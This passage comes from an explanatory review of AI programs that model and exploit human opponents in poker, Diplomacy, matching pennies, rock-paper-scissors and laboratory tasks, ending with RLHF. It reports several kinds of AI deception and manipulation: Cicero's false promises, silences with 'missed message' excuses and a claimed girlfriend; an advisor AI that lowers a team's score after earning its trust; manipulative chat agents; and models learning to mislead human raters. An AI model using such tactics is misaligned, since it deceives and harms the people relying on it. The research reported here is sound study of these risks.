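In a large game, however, programs have only an approximate equilibrium. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, that the program will never do worse than its original strategy would in the worst case. It tests three algorithms of this kind on simplified forms of poker. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, also start from the fact that ordinary strategies are already somewhat exploitable. They warn that existing methods often fail when the model is wrong or the opponent is deceptive.

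A newer approach is to train a neural network to recognize when it can safely exploit an opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gave a poker agent a record of all its previous hands against the current opponent. The agent trained against copies of itself and against hand-coded weak players, some too aggressive and others too cautious. In Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only by self-play.

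The agent did about as well against weak players it hadn't faced in training as against those it had, and it lost nothing against equilibrium opponents. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings fell by about half. Much of its advantage therefore came from adapting. The handwritten players imitate familiar human styles, but they never change their play in response to the agent. A person could deliberately play too cautiously for fifty hands and then exploit the agent's adjustment.

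### Language models at the poker table

Language models can read a long record of previous hands without special training, which makes them natural candidates for opponent modeling. *Game Arena* (2026) tests this. It instructs each model to play an equilibrium style by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. Without these instructions, a model might play cautiously to protect its chips or try to be entertaining.

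Most earlier competitions between poker programs treated every hand separately. In *Game Arena*, models can use what happened in earlier hands, and different models are dealt the same sequence of cards so that luck matters less. The models still face different situations once they make different choices. A model that wins more as a match goes on may be learning its opponent's habits, but that opponent is another language model rather than a person.

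Evidence on how well language models play poker in general is mixed. Murgoci and colleagues cite results from 2026 in which language models struggled to match specialized programs, especially against equilibrium play. *PokerSkill* (2026) presents a method for expert-level play that requires no additional training or equilibrium-solving software.

Unlike Libratus and Pluribus, language models have also learned from a great deal of human writing, including advice on the mistakes poker players make. To test whether this helps them exploit people, researchers could have a model play the same cards against people and equally strong programs, and compare how its winnings change as it sees more of each opponent's play.

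## Diplomacy agents and the need to model human players

Self-play was enough for Pluribus to beat professionals at six-player poker, but it has not been enough for Diplomacy, a board game in which players need allies. Noam Brown, who built Pluribus with Sandholm, also worked with colleagues at Meta on programs that could play Diplomacy with people.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power around the time of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. On each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, and an attack on a defended province needs this support. Players therefore depend on one another's help, but they are free to break their promises. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages, so they can signal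 their intentions only through their moves.

Under a common scoring system, if nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their supply center count divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. The scores add up to 100%, so equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### Self-play and human conventions

In Diplomacy, a player needs a model of people just to cooperate with them. Suppose two neighbours want to capture a province from a third player. One has to attack while the other supports, and it doesn't matter which one attacks. If both attack or both support, they capture nothing. "The eastern player attacks" and "the western player attacks" are both equilibria, because neither player gains by departing from the plan alone. If 90% of people follow the first convention, a program that has settled on the second will fail with 90% of its partners, however well it calculates.

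*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed how much modeling human players matters. Its program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. On each turn, DORA considers a limited set of likely orders for every player, estimates the value of the resulting positions, and computes an approximate equilibrium.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria, DORA was superhuman. After a correction for luck, it averaged 78% over 26 official games against top players of that version, who could practise against it as much as they liked. But it was also quite exploitable. A program that the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time.

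In the seven-player no-press game, DORA's results depended on its opponents. One copy of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA. But one copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, less than an equal one-seventh share (14.3%).

Incompatible conventions explain this better than weakness does. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second version of DORA by the same method and put each version alone among six copies of the other. The two versions scored 7.5% and 3.2%. If they had differed only in strength, the stronger one should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players.

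Starting from human data helped a lot. Another program began with networks trained on human games and kept taking its candidate moves from them during self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

### Planning that stays close to human play

A program that only imitates people fits in with their conventions but also copies their mistakes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, to maximize

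u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the policy's expected score given what the other players do, and τ is the policy of a network trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/τ) over the orders that π would choose. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π shifts towards orders that people rarely give. A larger λ means a larger penalty for departing from human play.

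If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the expected score of those orders. Suppose people choose plan A 80% of the time and plan B 20% of the time, although plan B's expected score is 0.1 higher.

| λ | Probability of choosing plan B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The player behaves almost exactly like the imitation network when λ is large, and nearly always picks the plan with the higher expected score when λ is small. In the second case, human habits affect its choice only when two plans are almost equally good.

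Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy with several values of λ, which sets how strongly its search is pulled towards human play. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network but scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. With λ at 0.001, piKL scored about 5% higher than a search with no pull towards human play and predicted human orders more accurately. DORA predicted only 29% of human orders.

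The method also worked in chess, where search that stayed close to Maia's predictions matched slightly more human moves than Maia alone. The earlier finding that search makes Maia less accurate evidently depended on how far the search could depart from those predictions.

### Diplodocus

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built piKL into self-play. Their program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture, some nearly imitating the average human and others playing closer to the best move. It predicts their moves using a range of λ values, then chooses its own with a very small λ, which allows its play to be less human-like than the play it predicts for others.

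The researchers compared two versions of Diplodocus with DORA and with BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation network. They trained BRBot with λ set to zero for itself and extremely high for the other players, which makes it the closest Diplomacy counterpart to Leela's odds networks.

Each game in a 200-game tournament had one program and six people, drawn from a pool of 62. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program, but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. The table compares each program's average score in these games with its score in a mixed pool of other programs, most of which used networks trained on human play.

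| Program | Among other programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA 32nd. Each program played only 50 games against people, so the scores in the right-hand column have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that these results are too uncertain to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. DORA's poor result is clearer, and it confirms with real people what the games against SearchBot had suggested.

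BRBot was the program most specialized against imitated humans. It did better among people than among programs, while Diplodocus did about equally well in both. A specialist against humans should show this pattern, but the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Even if BRBot was such a specialist, it wasn't the best program against people.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this is because the imitation network blunders more often than people do, so a best response to it relies on mistakes that people don't make. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. One thought that BRBot succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes, and two rated its cooperation as poor. The same approach worked much better for Leela, perhaps because a chess program that starts a queen down has little choice but to rely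 on its opponent's mistakes, whereas a Diplomacy player also needs other players to cooperate.

All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

### How Cicero negotiates

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, plays the full game, including the conversations. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero connects a language model to piKL. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and was trained on messages from about 40,000 human games.

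Cicero begins each turn by predicting everyone's orders from the board and its conversations. A network that imitates people makes the initial prediction, but on its own it would be easy to trick. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games, such messages mostly follow real agreements, so a program that only imitates people might leave Paris even if it had agreed to nothing and the move was a blunder. An algorithm called piKL corrects the predictions by also accounting for what each player stands to gain.

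Cicero then picks the orders that do best against the predicted ones, slightly favouring what it has said it would do. Before it writes to another player, it also selects orders for that player, choosing the ones that are best for Cicero among those the player is likely to accept. The language model drafts messages to fit both sets of orders, which the researchers call the intent. Cicero repeats this planning every time it sends or receives a message.

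Finally, filters discard messages that are nonsensical, don't match the intent, or would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a player of an attack.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, which is 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player gets in a seven-player game. Its score is usually described as more than double that of the humans because its opponents averaged 12.4%, but that average was lowered by Cicero's own success, since the six opponents in each game had to share whatever it didn't take. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

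### Strategy or persuasion?

Cicero could have won these games because it moved its units well or because it persuaded other players to help it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these two explanations.

The first experiment consisted of 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old human games. With the best kind of communication, they gained 0.2 more supply centers than with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. They gained 2.8 more when playing as France than as Russia. Copies of Cicero therefore get little from talking to each other, though this doesn't show that they get little from talking to people.

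Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It finished with more supply centers on average than people did for every power, but the margin varied widely. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0, while as Italy the difference was only 0.2. Copies of one program may coordinate more easily with each other than with a person, which would exaggerate Cicero's strength.

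To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded the orders each player planned before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as successful if the other player adopted it and hadn't already planned to. Both people and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
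| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero persuaded human players only half as often as other humans did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it won by manipulating them. It most likely won mainly because it chose better orders.

But the participants knew they were playing against a program, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. They perceived 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Some of its failure to persuade may therefore reflect distrust of machines, which could not have affected the 2022 league to the same degree. The measure may also underrate Cicero because Cicero tends to suggest orders that the other player is already likely to give. Meta reported that people in the league often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people.

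The low figure for people persuading Cicero means that their messages did little to change its orders, presumably because it always checks how a proposal would affect its own position. Cicero could therefore have had an advantage in negotiations without being especially persuasive.

### Risky moves and convenient excuses

The best evidence of tactics that work on people comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. Dharna and colleagues quote him on both programs.

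When Diplodocus played Germany, it often built mainly fleets, which are almost useless for defending Germany against France. Experienced players avoid this because it depends entirely on France not attacking. Most French players left Germany alone because they didn't see a Germany with fleets as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played Italy against Zijlstra's Austria. It moved into one of Zijlstra's home provinces, which normally means war, but then built fleets and supported his units in ways that had no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of friendship, and when he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

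An opponent playing France who calculated the best moves might have punished Germany's fleet opening, so the opening probably depends on how people respond. Diplodocus predicts other players partly from human games, so it could have learned that France usually stays away.

Dharna and colleagues have another explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards a high average score, while people often give more weight to avoiding the worst result. Zijlstra's comments support this. He suspects experienced players would do better on average if they copied the German opening, but he hates the idea of throwing away a good game. On this account, Diplodocus was taking good risks that people avoid, and its tactic needn't involve special knowledge of their weaknesses. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has tested the opening against opponents that are as strong as people but have different habits.

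Cicero's most human tactic was to go silent and then make an excuse. When it was about to do something that another player would dislike, it often stopped writing to that player. The language model still drafted honest messages, but the filter rejected them all because they would have hurt Cicero's position. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize and write that it hadn't seen the player's message in time. People frequently accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, but by then Cicero had improved its position. The excuse stopped working if Cicero used it repeatedly with the same player.

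The trick works because people do miss messages in a fast game, but it would make no sense to a player who knew that Cicero was a program. There is little sign that Cicero planned it. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero considers only how its messages affect the current turn, not how they affect relationships later in the game. Zijlstra thinks that Cicero apologized because people in the training data often did so after a silence. So the tactic seems to have come from imitating people and then filtering out messages that would hurt Cicero's position, without any model of why people forgive.

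### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to, and Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. In an interview reported in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Brown was more careful and acknowledged that Cicero would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

The best-known criticism is *AI Deception* (2023), a survey in which Park and colleagues went through Cicero's games and found many examples of deception that Meta's paper hadn't reported. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts one in which Cicero, playing France, promised to support England while secretly arranging an attack with Germany. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because they think Cicero never intended to keep the promise. In another case, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia. It also implied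 to a player that it had a girlfriend, which may have made it seem more trustworthy.

Cicero's design explains how both descriptions can be partly right. Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans for the current turn, so a statement about those orders is usually true when Cicero sends it. But it keeps replanning, and it doesn't have to tell the other player when its plans change. For later turns, the intended orders come from a network that imitates people, not from Cicero's own planning, so a promise about the future may not reflect any plan. The intents also contain only orders, so they don't limit what Cicero writes about its private life or about which messages it has seen.

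Bakhtin and colleagues admitted that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. The filter meant to catch such messages detected only 65% of them in a small test.

Wongkamjan and colleagues made the only systematic comparison between Cicero and people. Their software looked for messages in which the sender promised a move and then didn't make it. It flagged 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, so by this measure Cicero was the more reliable partner. However, about half of the flagged messages were false alarms, and the software couldn't detect a false offer of alliance, an omission or a lie about having a girlfriend. Cicero's low rate therefore doesn't refute the examples that Park and colleagues found.

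People also lied more often to Cicero than to one another. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2% of their messages to other people (45 of roughly 2,280). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

Keeping promises can be a good strategy even when no people are involved. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy programs that make formal agreements and can punish anyone who breaks one. A program that learned when to break its agreements still honoured 99.8% of them, because the other programs would retaliate. Cicero's honesty about its moves is therefore weak evidence that it had learned something about people in particular. Its missed-message excuse and its mention of a girlfriend are better evidence, since both depend on the listener believing that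 Cicero is human.

The same kind of strategic model can also help expose deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of the value of different positions to detect proposals that are probably deceptive.

### Language models at Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against the same set of opposing models, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models generally did better, and the smallest, with 24 billion parameters, scored lowest. The models still had error rates of 6–14%.

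The two strongest models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. o3 usually built up a large army and still stayed on good terms with the other players, who regarded Kimi-K2 very differently. Looking harmless while becoming dangerous would help against people too, but the players who stayed friendly with o3 were language models. They may trust different things than people do, just as the two versions of DORA had different conventions.

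*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) comes closer to comparing AI players with people. It uses a language model to sort the messages of both by negotiating tactic, and examines which tactics correlate with success. This could show whether language models negotiate like people, but a tactic that is common in won games may not have caused the wins. Cicero, for example, won most of its games against people even though it persuaded them less often than they persuaded each other.

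## Laboratory adversaries trained on records of human choices

In Diplomacy, it is hard to tell how much a program gains by predicting people and how much by choosing good orders. Some laboratory games are so simple that predicting the other player is the only skill involved. Machines began beating people at such games in the 1950s. In 2020, researchers used records of human choices to train programs that steer people towards a particular option.

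### Penny-matching machines

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger each built a machine at Bell Laboratories that played the game against their colleagues. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, gives a practical reason for building such a machine. The telephone industry served many people with changing needs, so a computer that could adjust to change might be useful.

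Shannon's machine looks for habits in how a player reacts to winning and losing. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the memo in which he explained it. The machine checks whether the player won the round before last, whether they then repeated their choice or switched, and whether they won the last round. For each of the eight possible combinations, it records whether the player repeated or switched the last two times it occurred. If they did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that they will do it again. Otherwise it plays at random.

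Suppose a player loses, switches, loses again and then switches back. If this happens twice in a row, the machine predicts another switch the next time the player loses, switches and loses.

The machine used two bits of memory for each of the eight situations, or 16 bits in all. According to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone, that was enough to beat everyone who played against it, because people who try to be unpredictable fall into patterns without noticing.

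Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, used the same eight situations but described them from its own side. For each one, it tracked whether repeating or switching would have won, and it followed this record more strictly if it had recently been winning in that situation. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) recount in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* that the engineers eventually connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, although it had only half as many relays. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, and Shannon's won all ten matches of 200 rounds, by an average of 113 to 87. So Shannon's method works on any opponent with the right kind of habits, whether a person or a machine.

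As in rock-paper-scissors, no method of predicting heads or tails gains an advantage over random play, because every prediction has a 50% chance of being right. *Mind Reader*, a student project by Satat, combined 26 predictors and had them play a random number generator in a race to 500 points. The game lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds, and the predictions were wrong about half the time.

Someone who knew Shannon's rule could do better than random play by repeating twice, then switching twice, and so on, in each of the eight situations. Whenever the last two reactions were the same, the machine would predict a third and be wrong. The rest of the time it would guess at random, so the player would win three-quarters of the rounds. Few people could keep track of all eight situations at once, and the people who played the machine at Bell Laboratories evidently didn't.

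*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019) describes a program that beat 27 of 30 volunteers. The program draws on cognitive hierarchy theory, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about what their opponent expects. It updates its model of the player throughout the game.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 52 students

In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 students each played 300 rounds against a program. The program contained several simple predictors, each using a different number of the player's most recent moves, from one to five, or one to ten for 11 of the students. Each predictor counted what the player had done after the same sequence of moves earlier in the match. In every round, the program followed whichever predictor would have scored best over the last few rounds.

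The program beat more than 95% of the students. With five predictors, it won an average of about 37 more rounds than it lost, and with ten, about 36 more. Against a random player, luck would typically produce a difference of about 14 in a single match. One student lost 198 rounds and won 47, while another finished four rounds ahead of the program. The students knew they were playing an AI, and Wang and colleagues paid them according to their results, so knowing that a machine is trying to predict them isn't enough to make people unpredictable.

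The students chose rock slightly more often than the other moves, on average 107 times out of 300, compared with 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. But a program that always played paper would have gained only about 10 rounds from this. Most of the advantage must have come from individual habits, and the best predictor varied greatly from student to student. The preference for rock may not be general either, since *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that studies disagree about it.

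People therefore cannot play randomly, but they do not necessarily follow the same pattern. So these programs start each match with almost no information about the player and learn during the game.

### Steering an imitation of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs, which they call adversaries, to exploit a model that imitates human choices. After most of the learning was done, they tested the adversaries on people whose choices they had not used in training.

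The imitation is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs so far. It is trained on records of people doing a task, so that it gives a higher probability to the choices they made. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had developed this kind of imitation in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), using data from 101 people, two-thirds of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression. The networks in the 2020 study had only three to ten units.

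The researchers then froze the imitation and trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary controls what the imitation sees or which of its choices are rewarded, and is itself rewarded when the imitation does what the researchers want. Training on real people would have been far too slow, because an adversary could need several hundred thousand training steps.

Finally, the researchers recruited new people online. In two of the three tasks, the imitation network tracked each person's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary, which could then adapt to that person. Leela's odds networks also faced imitated humans before real ones, but they were strong chess players from the start.

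| Task | People who supplied the records | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for even choice |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a random player or the fair adversary |
| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random player or the selfish adversary |

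All these differences had p-values below 0.001.

### Choosing between two squares

In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task.

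Under this constraint, neither square was better overall. Someone who always chose the target would have collected 25 rewards, the same as someone who always chose the other square, so the adversary could create a preference only through the timing of the rewards.

In simulations against the imitation, the adversary began by rewarding the target square repeatedly. Once the imitation had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards where it was unlikely to find them. The adversary then rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards without changing the imitation's preference much. If the imitation strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back.

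Another tactic worked when the imitation tended to alternate. After trying the other square without success, it usually went back to the target on the next turn. The adversary therefore placed a reward on the other square for that turn, when the imitation was unlikely to collect it.

To check how much these tactics depended on the opponent, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward from each option and updates that estimate after every result. They then tested each adversary against the other's opponent. The table shows how often each imitation chose the target. The figures for the swapped opponents come from Dezfouli and colleagues.

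| Adversary trained against | Imitation of people | Imitation of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning's choices | 58.1% | 73.8% |

The adversary trained on people's choices had about four-fifths less effect on Q-learning than on people, measured from the 50% that even choice would give. Testing it on Q-learning would have made it look nearly harmless, even though it could strongly influence people.

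The swap took place entirely in simulation, and Q-learning is only one possible comparison. It also isn't clear what it would mean for Q-learning and people to be equally strong at this task, so the 21-percentage-point difference doesn't quite measure human-specific advantage. But it comes much closer than anything available for Libratus or Cicero.

### Mistakes and misplaced trust

In the go/no-go task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary tried to cause as many errors as possible, but it could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about how a particular person was doing.

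The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, where people in the training records had made more mistakes. It didn't put them all there, presumably because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The resulting increase of 2.2 errors is small in absolute terms but amounts to 23%. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the comparison group earlier instead of assigning people to the two orders at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the increase. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

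The trust game has ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor receives 20 units and can send any number of them to the trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. If the investor sends all 20, the trustee receives 60, and the investor comes out ahead only if more than 20 come back.

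The selfish adversary aimed to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds. In the training records, investors usually sent more after the trustee returned a larger share. The adversary therefore returned a large share at first, as much as 75% if the investor had sent very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The fair adversary aimed to leave both players with equal totals. If the investor sent 10 units, the adversary returned about 30% of the tripled amount, leaving each with roughly 20. If the investor sent fewer than five, no repayment could equalize their totals, so in the early rounds the adversary returned a large share to encourage bigger investments. With a goal like this, the same training method can find ways to make people cooperate.

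### What the adversaries had learned

A chess engine with a poor model of its opponent can still win by calculating better, but these adversaries had hardly any general skill to rely on. Choosing which square to reward involves no calculation that would beat a strong opponent, and because the number of rewards was fixed, the adversaries couldn't simply give people more rewards for choosing the target. An adversary that couldn't predict people's choices would have had no way to produce a lasting preference. The success with the two squares is therefore good evidence that the adversaries targeted human weaknesses.

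The other tasks are less clear. Returning nothing in the last round of the trust game is the most profitable choice against any investor, and building up trust before exploiting it would work on any program that invests more after a good return. A random trustee is also a low standard for comparison, and a simple rule written by hand, such as returning half until the final rounds, might have done well too. In the go/no-go task, the adversary probably exploited tiredness or boredom, human weaknesses that would also lower people's results in a long chess match against an ordinary engine.

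All the adversaries that adapted to individuals did somewhat worse against people than against the imitation. With the two squares, the target's share fell from 76.4% to 70%, so about three-quarters of the effect remained. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those who supplied the records. They also point out that an adversary may push people into situations that are rare in ordinary play, where the imitation's predictions are less reliable. They kept the networks small partly to reduce this problem. BRBot, the Diplomacy program trained against imitated humans, may have had the same problem.

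The experiments also required very little judgment from participants. They received $0.40 plus one cent for each smiley face or unit earned, so an investor who never trusted the adversary would have made $2 on top of the basic payment. Each task was short and repetitive, and Dezfouli and colleagues do not mention warning participants that a program was trying to manipulate them. People who had more at stake, knew about the adversary or could practise against it might have resisted better. Wang's students lost despite a warning, but the players who beat Leela's odds bots mostly did so after practice.

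### Adversaries that give advice

*Learning to Lie* (2025) extends the approach from individuals to teams that take advice from an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for 10 rounds, then spent 15 rounds trying to lower the team's score. It planned its attack with a model of human behaviour, which was based on psychological theory for 12 teams and learned from data for 13 others.

Teams in both groups scored less than their first 10 rounds predicted, but the drop was statistically significant only with the learned model (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.12 for the theory-based one). The learned model also did significantly more damage than the theory-based one. The groups were small, and the comparison assumes that the teams would otherwise have kept scoring at the same rate. Still, an assistant can exploit trust it has earned, much as the selfish trustee did. The attacks also harmed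 teams of language models, so this weakness isn't unique to people.

Some AI agents can steer people without practising on an imitation of them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 233 participants that compared neutral agents with agents that had hidden manipulative goals. In financial decisions, 62.3% of people moved towards a harmful option after talking to a manipulative agent, compared with 35.8% after talking to a neutral one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the manipulative agents established psychological strategies did not make them more effective (59.6% in financial decisions and 41.5% in emotional ones), so the goal mattered more than explicit instructions about human weaknesses.

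*Position* (2025) argues that security tests of decisions made jointly by people and AI should include the people, because human factors change which attacks work. Its example is an attack that exploits the timing of people's actions.

### Images that mislead machines and people

Attacks designed to fool machines can also work on people. Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small changes to many pixels that make a network mistake a cat for a dog, for example. An attacker finds these changes by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. Researchers long assumed that people were immune.

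In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then created perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They flashed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds. In each session, people chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

People made more mistakes with the perturbed pictures. To check that the perturbation wasn't just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added it upside down, which caused fewer mistakes. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the original perturbation than with the upside-down one.

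In another version, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the answer favoured by the perturbation more often than chance would predict, so the perturbation was influencing what they saw and not only hiding detail. With unlimited time, people generally still recognized the perturbed pictures correctly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that a small effect remains without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture, such as one of an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. One version had been perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When the question changed to which looked more like a truck, people's choices shifted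 towards the truck version. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain that shift.

When the perturbations changed brightness by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to create the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The attack therefore worked better on the network than on people, and a test on machines would easily have revealed it. By contrast, the adversary trained on people's choices had little effect on the machine imitation of Q-learning.

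Evidence on how far human and machine vision share such weaknesses is mixed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined other kinds of adversarial image and found that people's agreement with networks was weak and highly variable. Some of that agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and it fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and more careful comparisons, and found a reliable but tiny effect.

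Even a shift from 50% to 52% would change about 20,000 choices in a million. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both suggest that perturbations might make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this.

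## Language models trained on human approval

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network to imitate human choices, then trained an adversary against it. Chatbot developers use a similar procedure to get good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

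The rater is therefore in the same position as the opponent in a game. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval of 65%. If the model improves and 60% of its answers are correct, approval rises to 70%. But approval also rises to 70% if half of its answers are still correct and raters approve 50% of the wrong ones. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to find.

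A trick that fools only the reward model does limited harm, because people will notice the bad answers and reject them. To mislead people, it must also fool real raters, just as the traps of Leela's odds networks worked on real players as well as imitated ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with language models.

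### Raters with a time limit

In the first of two tasks, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the full passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

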